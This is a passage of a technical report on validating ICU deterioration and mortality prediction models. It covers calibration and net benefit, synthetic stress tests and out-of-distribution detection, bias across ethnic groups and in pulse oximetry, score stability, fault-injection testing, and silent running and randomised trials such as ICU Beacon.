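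There is less evidence for patients with COVID-19. *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023) found that the death rate had shifted far from the 8% in the model's training data, but the team knew the outcomes of only 43 patients. *Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality* tested predictions of death from COVID-19 in the general adult population. The predictions were well calibrated until the end of April 2020, apart from slight underestimation at the highest risks. In May and June they were clearly wrong for high-risk people, and recalibration improved them. A new disease can apparently make a model's probabilities outdated within months.

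Some registries routinely recalibrate their prediction models. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’* adjusts APACHE IV for Dutch ICUs from 2013 to 2023, letting the intercept and slope vary by calendar year. Expected deaths then follow the national trend, so the results mainly compare units with each other and show little about whether Dutch intensive care as a whole has improved.

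### From a probability to a decision

A calibrated probability lets a hospital derive the alarm threshold from the costs of errors. Suppose that catching a real event has a benefit B and a false warning has a cost C. At a risk of p, a warning is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. The threshold t is the point where the two are equal:

t ÷ (1 − t) = C ÷ B

If staff consider one caught failure worth nine wasted visits, the threshold t is 10%. This works only if about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% go on to have the failure. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues give an example from heart disease, where two British models had almost the same AUROC, 0.771 and 0.776. At a threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the other, which overestimated risk, selected 206.

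Net benefit measures whether the resulting decisions do more good than harm. For N predictions:

net benefit = true warnings ÷ N − (false warnings ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, each false warning counts one-ninth as much as a true one. An alarm that gives 27.9 true and 67.8 false warnings per 1,000 time points therefore has a net benefit of 0.0279 − 0.0678 ÷ 9 = 0.020, the same as giving 20 true warnings per 1,000 time points and no false ones. Having no alarm has a net benefit of 0, and if 31 of the 1,000 time points precede a failure, warning at every time point has a net benefit of −0.077.

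If staff instead considered a caught failure worth only two wasted visits, the correct threshold would be 33%. A model that overestimates risk might still give all the same warnings at that threshold. Their net benefit would be −0.006, so the unit would be better off without the alarm. In the ovarian study by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, the rebalanced models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% or more.

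Van Calster, Collins and colleagues recommend reporting net benefit alongside AUROC, a calibration curve and a plot of the predicted risks in patients with and without the event. They argue against AUPRC, which many ICU researchers use, because it ignores patients who are correctly not flagged and has no clear link to the harms of errors. That is a fair objection to using AUPRC to decide whether an alarm is worth having. Precision at the chosen threshold is still useful, because staff can use it to estimate what share of their visits will be unnecessary.

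Calibration matters less when a unit sets its alarm threshold by the number of warnings it can handle. If staff can answer 20 alarms a day, they can set the threshold at the score that produces 20. If the odds of every prediction doubled, they could adjust the threshold and flag the same patients. Uddin and colleagues tested a similar rule by flagging the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk. In the MIMIC-IV test sets, this caught 44% to 50% of deaths with a precision of 62% to 67%. In eICU, it caught 40% with a precision of 48%.

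Such a unit should not show staff the score as a percentage. It still needs to check calibration in each patient group, because a model that overestimates risk only in neurosurgical patients would raise most of the 20 alarms for them and miss sicker patients elsewhere.

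## Testing for dangerous blind spots

Even a well-calibrated model can fail in states that are very rare in the test set. AUROC averages over all the patients who died, so ranking a few of them badly barely changes it. Suppose 20 of the 400 deaths in a test set were in patients with very low blood sugar. If the model's AUROC is 0.86 for the other 380 but it ranks those 20 no better than chance, the overall AUROC is still 0.84. An average can also obscure worse performance in a large group. For example, circEWS missed a larger share of circulatory failures in neurological patients than in other patients.

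Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, can be even more misleading. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, rebuilt the mortality model from the MIMIC-III benchmark and found that its predictions were correct for 89.6% of patients. Only 11.6% of the test patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would have been correct for 88.4%. The model's recall, the share of deaths it flagged, was just 25.5%. A lower threshold would have caught more deaths, so low recall alone doesn't prove that a model has a blind spot, which is a dangerous state in which the score stays too low for any usable threshold to catch it.

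### Artificial patients in critical condition

Real test sets contain few patients in any one extreme state, so Pias, Afrose and colleagues made artificial test sets for *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025). They trained models on the MIMIC-III benchmark and a similar one from eICU to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. Then they took the records of five Boston survivors with healthy, steady values and changed the vital signs to critical levels.

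To alter the breathing rate, for example, a program picked a value, such as 6 breaths a minute, and generated 48 hourly readings that varied randomly around it. It left the patient's other values alone and repeated this for breathing rates across the whole range seen in the database. Other cases changed two or six vital signs at once. A further set changed the patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness from 3 to 15 by adding scores for eye, speech and movement responses.

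A method called gradient ascent produced twelve cases from the records of three other survivors. It calculates which small changes to a record would most increase the LSTM's error, makes them and repeats. Because the LSTM correctly predicts survival at first, increasing its error means raising the predicted risk of death. The resulting records show changes such as a steady fall in blood pressure over two days.

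This produced 177,507 cases. Two doctors reviewed 18 of them, and the team labelled the rest using published normal ranges. If a vital sign stayed in a critical range, the correct answer was "death". The table shows how many of these cases three of the MIMIC-III models recognised. The channel-wise LSTM processes each variable separately before combining them.

| Altered records | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
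|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign critical | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several vital signs critical | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Gradual deterioration | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The abstract says that the models missed 66% of "injuries", but the main text doesn't show how that figure was calculated. The six percentages in the table average 36.5%, so the models missed about 63.5% of the steadily critical cases. They missed 56% of the gradual ones.

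The two LSTMs and a transformer missed a very low breathing rate and a very high temperature, which were among the worst abnormalities. The LSTMs also hardly reacted to abnormal blood sugar or low oxygen. XGBoost responded little to any change. A random forest did well on most vital signs but missed very fast breathing.

Logistic regression failed because it gives each input a single weight. Its predicted risk can therefore only rise or only fall as temperature increases, although very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous. The weight for temperature was negative, so a fever lowered the predicted risk. When six vital signs were critically high at once, the model predicted a lower risk for every altered patient than for the healthy original.

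However, it did best on consciousness, predicting a risk of at least 30% for every severe injury. The channel-wise LSTM predicted a 1% risk for a patient who scored 10 on the coma scale and a 58% risk for one who scored 12, although a higher score means the patient is more alert. Adding artificial deaths to the training data helped very little, probably because they resembled the deaths already there.

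### Whether the models were wrong

Virginia Tech's press release, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, says that hospitals using these models would miss 66% of critical injuries. The experiment can't show that, because a bedside monitor would sound an alarm at 6 breaths a minute whatever the model predicted, and many of the "death" labels are doubtful.

Treated patients often survive values that look fatal. In *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021) studied patients whose arterial oxygen saturation was below 88% while a skin sensor showed a higher value. Depending on ethnic group, 74% to 79% of them left hospital alive, so a predicted risk of death of 21% to 26% would have been about right. Pias and colleagues counted any prediction below roughly 22% as a miss. The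 artificial patients in Pias and colleagues' tests stayed in a critical range for up to 48 hours, so a higher risk may be correct for them. Still, labelling a single abnormality as "death" overstates the risk in most cases.

Some of the altered records are also physiologically impossible. The benchmark includes systolic pressure (the peak pressure in each heartbeat), diastolic pressure (the lowest) and MAP, which must lie between the two. The six vital signs listed as altered include systolic and diastolic pressure but not MAP, so a record could apparently combine pressures of 60 and 35 mmHg with a MAP of 85. It's hard to say what a model should predict from that.

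The large number of cases adds less evidence than it seems to, because nearly all of them are variations on five people. The critical cases also test only recall, so a model that predicted death for everyone would have scored 100%. The LSTM had an advantage on the gradual cases because the program built them by raising the LSTM's own predictions.

The wrong-way responses are harder to dismiss, because a prediction should not fall as the same patient gets worse, even if the patient's true risk is unknown. Some scores were also far too low under any reasonable label. For example, the channel-wise LSTM gave scores of 1% to 8% to patients with a body temperature below 34 °C for two days.

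A fair version of the test would start from several hundred patients and change linked values together, so that MAP stays consistent with systolic and diastolic pressure, and lactate rises after hours of poor blood flow. It would check that making a patient worse never lowers the predicted risk, instead of using yes-or-no labels. It would also compare the predictions for each abnormality with the death rate among real patients who had it. If 25 of 100 such patients died, the estimated death rate would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, so testing rare states would require records from several hospitals. The test should also include harmless changes, to catch models whose predictions shift too much in response.

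The method suits a circulatory-failure alarm better than a mortality model. If lactate is 3 mmol/l and MAP falls from 80 to 67 mmHg, the patient nearly meets the definition of circulatory failure, so a score that doesn't change is clearly wrong.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Pias and colleagues suggest screening out patients who differ too much from the training data before the model scores them. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, tested whether the uncertainty of mortality models could identify such patients in MIMIC-III and eICU. Signs of uncertainty, such as a prediction near 50% or disagreement between several models, mostly failed to identify them.

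In one experiment, researchers multiplied a randomly chosen input by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Most of the models became more confident as the value became less plausible. Logistic regression illustrates why. Suppose each extra mmol/l of lactate adds 0.3 to the log odds of death, and a patient with a lactate of 2 has a 10% risk. If a unit error records the lactate as 18, the log odds rise by 4.8 and the predicted risk becomes 93%. The further the value lies beyond the training data, the closer the prediction gets to certainty. Neural networks behave similarly, because the boundaries they draw between groups of patients extend indefinitely.

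The team also left whole groups of patients out of training and checked whether the models were less certain about them. The models were noticeably less certain only about newborns. For emergency admissions in MIMIC-III, the uncertainty estimates were barely better than guessing at identifying the left-out patients, even though the models ranked these patients' risk of death less accurately (AUROC 0.71 to 0.74) than that of patients in general (about 0.85).

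Other methods don't use the model's prediction and instead measure how much a patient's data differ from the training data. An autoencoder, for example, compresses a record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It learns to rebuild familiar patients' records well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar patient. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared 24 methods on MIMIC-IV and eICU. The table gives the AUROC for telling unfamiliar MIMIC-IV inputs from familiar ones. A score below 0.5 means the method tends to score unfamiliar inputs as more normal than familiar ones.

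| Unfamiliar input | Autoencoder | Confidence of a simple neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Patients from eICU | 0.998 | 0.134 |
| Patients from other units, after training on a heart unit | 0.794 | 0.660 |
| Younger patients, after training on those over 70 | 0.568 | 0.524 |
| One value multiplied by 10 | 0.764 | 0.457 |
| One value multiplied by 1,000 | 0.866 | 0.218 |

The nearly perfect score for eICU patients is less useful than it looks. Ulmer and colleagues found that mortality models trained on either MIMIC-III or eICU worked well on the other, even though the two datasets hardly overlap. A filter that blocked unfamiliar patients would have rejected almost everyone at the new hospital for little benefit. The poor score for age may not matter much either, since many 68-year-olds resemble 72-year-olds. The emergency admissions are more worrying because both the filter and the model failed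 on them.

Tenfold errors occur in practice when units get mixed up. A range check will stop a heart rate of 800, but it will pass a C-reactive protein result that is ten times too high, since real results vary that much. The problem is also unsolved outside intensive care. Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025), in *TS-OOD*, tested methods for detecting unusual data on time series from other fields and found that most of the leading ones performed poorly.

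For now, these detectors seem most useful for flagging a broken data link or a new device. They can't reliably identify patients whose predictions are wrong.

### Sex, ethnicity and insurance

A detector may overlook groups for whom the model performs poorly, so a hospital has to check those groups directly. In the Boston test data, Röösli and colleagues found that the benchmark model ranked Black patients by risk less accurately than White patients. It also performed worse for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, than for privately insured patients, although the two groups had almost the same death rate. It performed about equally well for men and women.

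The team then ran the model on 6,407 ICU stays at Stanford. The gap for Black patients remained, while the one for Medicaid patients disappeared but returned when the team retrained the model on Stanford's data. At Stanford, the model also underestimated women's risk more than men's. These comparisons rest on few deaths. Among Black patients, there were probably about 30 deaths in the Boston test set and only a handful in the test set for the retrained model.

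A larger study found no such disadvantage with an older score. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* covers 122,919 eICU admissions, in which APACHE IVa had an AUROC of 0.87 for Black patients, 0.86 for White and Asian patients and 0.89 for Hispanic patients. It overestimated mortality in all four groups. Unequal accuracy therefore depends on the model and the hospital, and a good result elsewhere doesn't rule it out.

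A model can treat groups equally and still predict different average risks for them. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* notes that admission rates differ between groups, so forcing the predicted rates to match would make them wrong. It recommends comparing calibration or error rates instead. For an ICU model, that means reporting recall, false alarms and calibration for each group at the threshold staff will use, along with the number of events behind each figure.

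### When the sensor is biased

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen saturation of the blood by shining light through the skin, usually at a fingertip. It tends to read too high in patients with darker skin. Wong and colleagues compared 87,971 oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within the next five minutes. They counted hidden low oxygen when the oximeter showed at least 88% but the true saturation was lower. This affected about 7% of Black patients, 6% of Hispanic patients and 5% of White and Asian patients. The risk of it was 5% at a reading of 94% in White patients, but at 97% in Black patients. (The records gave ethnicity, which is only a rough guide to skin colour.)

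If the oximeter reads 94% when the true value is 86%, a model that uses the reading will tend to underestimate the risk. The bias can also affect the labels. The Guangzhou alarm counts an event when the oximeter shows less than 90%. If the device reads too high, the alarm doesn't sound and no event is recorded, so the test counts the lack of an alarm as correct. A fairness check based on those labels would not detect the problem.

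*Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans, found that oximeter readings were both more biased and less consistent in Black patients. Subtracting a fixed amount from the readings wouldn't solve the problem, because one accurate reading was weaker evidence that the next would be accurate. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* tried to estimate arterial oxygen pressure from oximeter readings. Its neural network had a typical error of about 85 mmHg in White patients and 89 mmHg in Black patients, and a normal arterial oxygen pressure is itself roughly that size.

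Arterial blood samples measure oxygen more reliably than pulse oximeters, but in Wong and colleagues' data, staff took them in 5.6% of White patients' hospital visits and 2.8% of Black patients' visits. Developers should use the arterial value for the label when available and report how many patients in each group had none. It is less certain how much harm results when oximeters miss low blood oxygen. The review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* found that these patients fare worse, but that the evidence was too limited for firm conclusions about differences between ethnic groups.

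### Scores that jump

Suppose a patient's predicted risk goes from 20% to 50% and back to 22% within ten minutes, while the patient looks the same. A nurse who sees this a few times will start waiting for the next update before acting, even when the rise is real.

Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, introduced a benchmark that measures these jumps. It takes every pair of predictions for a patient that are no more than ten minutes apart and calculates:

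stability score = average of (|difference in risk| ÷ time between the predictions)

Lower scores are better. If predictions at five-minute intervals are 20%, 50% and 22%, the risk changes by 6, 5.6 and 0.2 percentage points a minute across the three pairs of predictions, an average of 3.9. A steady rise from 20% to 21% to 22% scores 0.2. The benchmark also counts "flips", the number of times the risk crosses 50% in either direction. These are its results for death in hospital within 12 hours in MIMIC-IV, with flips counted over a six-hour window.

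| Model | AUROC | Stability score | Flips per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.812 | 0.010 | 0.7 |
| Random forest | 0.807 | 0.020 | 0.8 |
| Mamba (a network for long sequences) | 0.787 | 0.028 | 1.3 |
| GPT-2 (a small transformer) | 0.760 | 0.032 | 2.8 |
| GPT-2, forecasting the record first | 0.711 | 0.0001 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B (a large language model) | 0.861 | 0.304 | 1.7 |

Qwen3 ranked these patients best without any training on the task, but its predicted risks jumped about ten times as much as those of Mamba and the standard GPT-2. It was the least stable model on all six benchmark tasks. How much less stable is unclear for some tasks, because the paper gives its score for dangerously high potassium as 10.67 in one place and 0.28 in another. The team also sampled the model's words partly at random, so the same record could produce different risks. Turning off the random sampling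 or averaging several answers might remove some of the jumps.

A low stability score isn't always good. A model that gave every patient the same risk would score zero, the best possible result, yet the predicted risk should jump when a patient starts to bleed. Keoliya and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for real changes in the patient's condition. Pias and colleagues warn that training a model to be smooth can make it even slower to react to a critical change. A fairer test would measure jumps only when the new data are nearly the same as the old.

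A simple rule can stop an alarm from going off repeatedly when the predicted risk hovers around the threshold, without changing the model. The alarm can switch on at 30% and switch off only when the risk drops below 20%.

### Tests to run before use

A hospital can replay old records through a copy of the live system and insert faults on purpose. It should write down the expected behaviour first, because almost any output looks reasonable afterwards.

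The most important thing to look for is a missing measurement that the model reads as a healthy value. Pias and colleagues prepared the data for their networks in the usual way, filling each gap with the last reading, or with a normal value if there was none, and adding a marker to show that the value was filled in. Röösli and colleagues found that 17.3% of the Boston stays had no blood pH measurement in the first 48 hours. A model that ignores the marker treats all of those patients as having a normal pH.

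| Fault | How to imitate it | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor failure | Set MAP to 0, remove it for 30 minutes, then freeze it at 75 mmHg for two hours | The screen shows that blood pressure data are missing or suspect. The risk doesn't fall because of a filled-in value, and the monitor's own alarm still works. |
| Missing lactate | Delete the latest result, then every result | The screen shows the age of the last result, or that there is none. Deleting a high result doesn't make the patient look healthy. |
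| Wrong units | Send a lactate of 18 mg/dl labelled as 18 mmol/l, and a norepinephrine rate in ml/h as a dose | The system holds back any value that conflicts with the patient's other data and alerts technical staff. It shows no risk based on that value until someone has checked it. |
| Delayed data | Hold back laboratory results for two hours and vital signs for 15 minutes, then deliver them out of order | The screen marks the score as out of date. Late results go into the record at the right time and don't set off alarms about the past. |
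| Extreme values | Lower all three blood pressures together in small steps, and replay real patients with a lactate above 15 mmol/l | The risk never falls as the patient gets worse. The system keeps real extremes and doesn't replace them with an average. |

The wrong-units test is the hardest to pass, because a lactate of 18 mmol/l is possible in a dying patient. The system has to compare the value with the previous result and the blood pressure, and if that doesn't show whether the value is real, a person should check with the laboratory. The hospital should also test each fault on data from patients of different ages, ethnic groups and diagnoses, since a filled-in value that is harmless after planned surgery may hide a collapse in someone with sepsis.

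## Trying the model on patients

Replaying old records shows how the software handles bad data, but not how staff will respond to a score or whether patients will do better because of it. A hospital can find that out in three stages. In the first, called silent running, the hospital runs the model on current patients but hides its output from the staff treating them. Next, in a small supervised trial, a few trained staff see the output, and someone reviews every warning and what followed it. Finally, a controlled trial compares patients whose staff see the output with similar patients whose staff don't.

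| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Whether live data arrive on time, how many alarms staff would get and how accurate they would be | How staff respond | Late or missing inputs, more alarms than the unit agreed to accept, or poor recall in a large group of patients |
| Small supervised trial | Whether staff understand the warnings, and what they do about them | Whether fewer patients die | Staff ignore most warnings, a false warning leads to harmful treatment, or nobody records the response |
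| Controlled trial | Whether patients do better | Whether the benefit will last, or occur in other hospitals | More deaths or other serious harm among patients whose staff see the output |

The hospital should write down each limit as a number before the stage begins, such as 30 alarms a day in a 20-bed unit. A number is easy to check, but if the limit is just "too many alarms", a team that has spent a year on the project can always argue about whether it has been reached.

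### Silent running

During silent running, staff don't see the model's scores, so the model doesn't affect patients' outcomes. This is therefore the last chance to measure recall, precision and calibration before the model starts to influence care. The heart-failure protocol *Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict 30-Day Re-Admissions* acknowledges that hidden predictions can't show how performance changes once doctors see them.

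Three months is long enough to check a circulatory-failure alarm roughly, but too short to do the same for a mortality model. About a quarter of admissions in the HiRID benchmark included a circulatory failure. At that rate, a unit with 500 admissions a year would see about 30 such admissions in three months. At a mortality of 8.1%, it would have about 10 deaths.

A model often loses inputs when it goes live. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* (Wingert, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this at a Los Angeles hospital. The model predicts death in hospital after surgery, so its patients are not mainly ICU patients, but the technical problems are the same. The live version had 32 inputs, down from 58, because the live data store could hold only a limited number. Two of the dropped inputs, the procedure code and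 the case number, did not exist until after the operation. The clinical inputs reached the live model only every six hours.

The original model had an AUROC of 0.925, and the live one had about 0.87. Some of that drop is probably due to the difference in patients, since the original test included outpatients, who rarely die. The live model's AUPRC was 0.111, hardly better than the 0.103 for the fitness grade that doctors already give patients before surgery.

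Silent running is also a good time to collect predictions from staff. *A study on intensive care early event prediction*, by Burger, Pasquier and colleagues in Bern, compared ICU clinicians with published models at predicting imminent circulatory and respiratory failure, and early results favoured the models. If a hospital's staff already predict most of the failures the alarm catches, it has little reason to go on to the next stage.

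### A small supervised trial

The Los Angeles team began its pilot in March 2022, ten months after the model went live. About ten anaesthetists took turns reviewing a list of high-risk patients on weekdays. Each patient's record linked to a three-question survey about what the anaesthetist had done, but the response rate was only 9.4%. The anaesthetists reported assessing 260 cases and intervening in 35, for example by ordering more tests or recommending a particular anaesthetic. Mortality did not change significantly.

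The pilot showed that the software could deliver a list to the right people, but not whether the list helped anyone. With so few responses, it is unclear how often staff used the list. Patients who had an intervention tended to have more complications, probably because anaesthetists intervened for the sickest. Wingert and colleagues call these comparisons purely exploratory.

When an ICU tests an alarm, nurses should record their response as they answer it. With one tap, they could record whether they already knew about the problem, took new action or found nothing wrong. During testing, a doctor should examine the patient before anyone gives a treatment because of a warning, and nobody should withdraw treatment because of a score.

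### How acting on a prediction changes the data

Once staff act on predictions, the recorded outcomes no longer show whether the predictions were right. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk of circulatory failure for each of 100 patients. Without a warning, 40 would develop it. Staff treat all 100, which halves the risk, and only 20 develop it. An analyst who compares the 20 events with the 40 predicted will wrongly conclude that the model overestimates risk.

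Recalibration then lowers the prediction for such patients from 40% to 20%. If the alarm threshold is 30%, the next 100 patients set off no alarm and staff don't treat them early, so 40 of them have circulatory failure, compared with 20 when alarms prompted early treatment.

A mortality model can cause the opposite error. Suppose it correctly gives 100 patients a 95% risk of death, so that five would survive with full treatment. Staff decide that treatment is futile and withdraw it from all 100, and they all die. The deaths seem to confirm the prediction, although five were avoidable. Recalibrating the model on these deaths would raise the predicted risk to nearly 100%, giving doctors even less reason to continue treating similar patients.

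The table adds 100 low-risk patients to each example, five of whom have the event whatever staff do.

| | Alarm that prevents failures | Prediction that leads to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk in the high-risk group | 40% | 95% |
| Events in that group before staff used the model | 40 | 95 |
| Events in that group afterwards | 20 | 100 |
| AUROC before | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| AUROC afterwards | 0.67 | 0.98 |

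A hospital that watched only the AUROC would switch off the alarm that helped and keep the model that led to five deaths.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens. In their example, a cancer centre wants to give fewer dying patients radiotherapy, so it reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. These are patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats the patients who benefit least. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner than before, and the model separates the two groups even better.

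The proof covers a simple case in which one yes-or-no feature divides the patients into two groups and, before the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment helps both groups and doctors now give it only to patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUROC will stay the same or rise. The AUROC alone therefore can't show whether the change harmed patients, as it does if doctors used to treat everyone, or helped them, as it does if doctors used to treat no one.

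They also prove that if a model's predictions are well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, the model has not usefully changed treatment. Either doctors treated the same patients as before, or they changed treatment only where it had no effect. This applies to models meant to guide treatment. A mortality model for comparing units or planning beds isn't meant to change outcomes, so it can stay calibrated and still be useful.

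In a real ICU, doctors already treat many high-risk patients, and an alarm mainly changes how early they do so. The proof doesn't cover that case, so a hospital can't use it to tell whether a fall in AUROC is a good sign. But a successful warning still prevents the event that would have shown it was right.

### Feedback loops in intensive care

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to intensive care in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. van Amsterdam is a co-author, so the two papers are not independent. In their invented example, a hospital decides not to offer ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. For patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, the model predicts 9%. They no longer get ECMO, more of them die, and a model retrained on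 the new records predicts 0%. ECMO might improve in the meantime, but the hospital would never find out, because it no longer gives it to these patients.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues estimated the size of such effects by simulating the use of models on 130,000 ICU admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often staff followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

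| Simulated scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Staff use a mortality model, then developers retrain it once | Its specificity falls by 9% to 39% |
| Staff use a kidney-injury model, then developers build a mortality model | The mortality model's specificity is 8% to 15% lower |
| Staff use both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The specificity figures are for a recall of 90%. A retrained model loses specificity because its new training data include patients who looked as if they would die but survived because of treatment. The model therefore underestimates how dangerous measurements like theirs are. To catch the same share of deaths, staff then have to lower the warning threshold, which causes more false warnings.

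The ranges are wide because they depend on assumptions about staff and treatment, and a hospital rarely knows in advance which assumptions will hold. The simulation doesn't show how much performance a real model would lose, but even the mildest retraining case clearly reduced performance. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that works in every setting, and suggest that hospitals may have to record when a model was in use. An alarm's log should therefore include every score, every warning and the treatment that followed, starting on the first day staff see the output.

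Feedback can also occur within hours, as when a warning prompts a lactate test and the test itself raises the score. The same could happen with a model that uses nurses' charting patterns as a sign of concern, like the one in the trial protocol *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*.

Some models try to avoid the problem by predicting the outcome under a stated treatment, such as the risk of death with and without ECMO. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this approach where it is feasible. Developers should ideally train such models on randomised trial data. If they use ordinary records, they have to assume that the records contain every important reason for a doctor's choice of treatment, which is doubtful in intensive care. A hospital that uses an ordinary model needs a fair comparison before it starts using the model, and then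 monitoring that accounts for the effects of treatment.

### Why the trial needs a control group

The simplest test compares patients from before and after a hospital turns on the model. But staffing, drugs and the mix of patients also change over time, and any of these could affect mortality. Randomisation avoids this problem because both groups go through the same changes.

A trial can randomise patients or whole units. *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients using a machine learning algorithm* (Sjövall and Persson, 2022) describes randomising 305 ICU patients in Malmö to sepsis alerts or standard care. The algorithm ran on everyone, but staff saw no alerts for the standard-care group. This is a good design because the hidden predictions show how the model performs on patients whose care it hasn't changed. Its weakness is contamination, where the model also affects the control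 group's care. For example, a nurse who gets alerts for one patient may start looking for the same signs in the patient in the next bed.

A cluster-randomised trial, which randomises whole units, reduces contamination but needs more patients. Even a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 8,000 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in ICU mortality, from 8.1% to about 6.5%.

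The review *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026) argues that models change too fast for ordinary randomised trials, so a model may be out of date by the time its trial ends. It also argues that a change in the definition of a disease, such as the 2016 change for sepsis, would ruin a trial in progress. The first point has some force, but the second is weaker, because a new definition would affect both groups at once and would not change how deaths are counted. A team can also freeze the model for the length of the trial. The result then shows whether acting on such warnings helps patients, which remains useful after a small update.

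### The ICU Beacon trial

The most relevant trial for circulatory failure is in Bern, at the hospital where Hyland and colleagues developed circEWS. ETH Zurich's *ICU Background Early Awareness for Critical deterioratiON (BEACON)* tests ICU Beacon, software that gives staff scores for possible organ deterioration. The hospital's two adult ICUs each have two sub-units. In each ICU, the researchers randomly choose one sub-unit to receive the scores while the other gives standard care, and the two swap after a set period. The researchers plan to enrol 1,962 patients.

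No new patients join the study for two weeks around each swap. The researchers stop counting a patient's outcomes when the patient's sub-unit swaps or when the patient moves to another unit for logistical reasons. Each patient therefore counts under only one condition, but the trial loses part of the follow-up of those who stay longest, who are often the sickest.

The main outcome is a win ratio. To calculate one, researchers compare each patient in one group with each patient in the other, starting with the most important outcome. If only one of the two survived, that patient wins. If both survived, the next outcome decides, such as who spent fewer hours in organ failure. Then:

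win ratio = pairs won by the treated group ÷ pairs lost by the treated group

The table shows two invented trials, each with 100 patients per group and therefore 10,000 pairs. For simplicity, a pair in which both patients died counts as a tie.

| | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths with the alarm | 8 | 10 |
| Deaths without it | 10 | 8 |
| Pairs won and lost on survival | 920 and 720 | 720 and 920 |
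| Pairs won and lost on hours in organ failure | 3,000 and 2,700 | 3,300 and 2,700 |
| Win ratio | 1.15 | 1.11 |

The win ratio uses more of the data than a count of deaths, so a trial of about 2,000 patients has a better chance of detecting a benefit. But in trial B it favours the alarm even though more patients died in the alarm group. Most pairs consist of two survivors, so the less important outcome decides most of them. Readers of the Beacon results should therefore look at deaths separately. The Beacon team will also adjust for patients' APACHE scores at admission, which makes the comparison fairer.

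An outcome that depends on how often staff test patients would also be a problem. If Beacon scores lead staff to measure lactate more often, staff will record more circulatory failures in the Beacon group, even if its patients are no sicker.

The design's greatest weakness is that it has only four clusters. The swap cancels out lasting differences between sub-units, such as one always taking more heart patients, but not local events, such as an outbreak of infection in one sub-unit during its Beacon period. With one of two sub-units chosen in each ICU, there are only 2 × 2 = 4 possible starting arrangements, so even the most favourable of the four results would occur by chance one time in four. To draw a firmer conclusion, the analysts have to treat patients as separate pieces of evidence and make assumptions about how alike patients in the same sub-unit are.

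Contamination probably makes the alarm look less useful than it is. Doctors and nurses may work in both sub-units of an ICU, and after a swap, staff who have used Beacon care for control patients. Most patients leave within two weeks, but staff still remember what they learned from using Beacon.

The trial has started but has no results yet. The later version of ETH Zurich's entry lists it as recruiting, with a start date of 1 December 2025, but some directories show an August 2025 version that lists it as not yet recruiting. Under the original timetable, collection of the main outcome would finish in May 2027 and the study would be complete that November. This was based on a start in August 2025, so the results may come later.

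### A trial that changed no treatment

In *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (November 2026), Gim, Lim and colleagues report what they call a confirmatory trial of DeepiCARS, a commercial model approved in South Korea. It scores ICU patients' risk of cardiac arrest from 0 to 100. Two of the five authors work for its maker, VUNO.

The trial used stored records of 107 patients who had an arrest and 107 similar patients who did not, and it changed nobody's care. In this report's terms, it comes before silent running. A strength of the trial is that the team fixed the sample size and the success criterion in advance. The trial would count as a success if the lower end of the AUROC's margin of error reached 0.80. The model's AUROC was 0.943.

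The team also tested the unchanged model on 30,487 admissions at another Korean hospital, where the AUROC was 0.959. A SOFA alarm set at 11 points or more and a DeepiCARS alarm set at a score of 66 each went off about seven times a day per 20 beds, counting at most one alarm per patient in each eight-hour period. At those thresholds, DeepiCARS flagged 80% of the time points in the 12 hours before an arrest, compared with 50% for SOFA.

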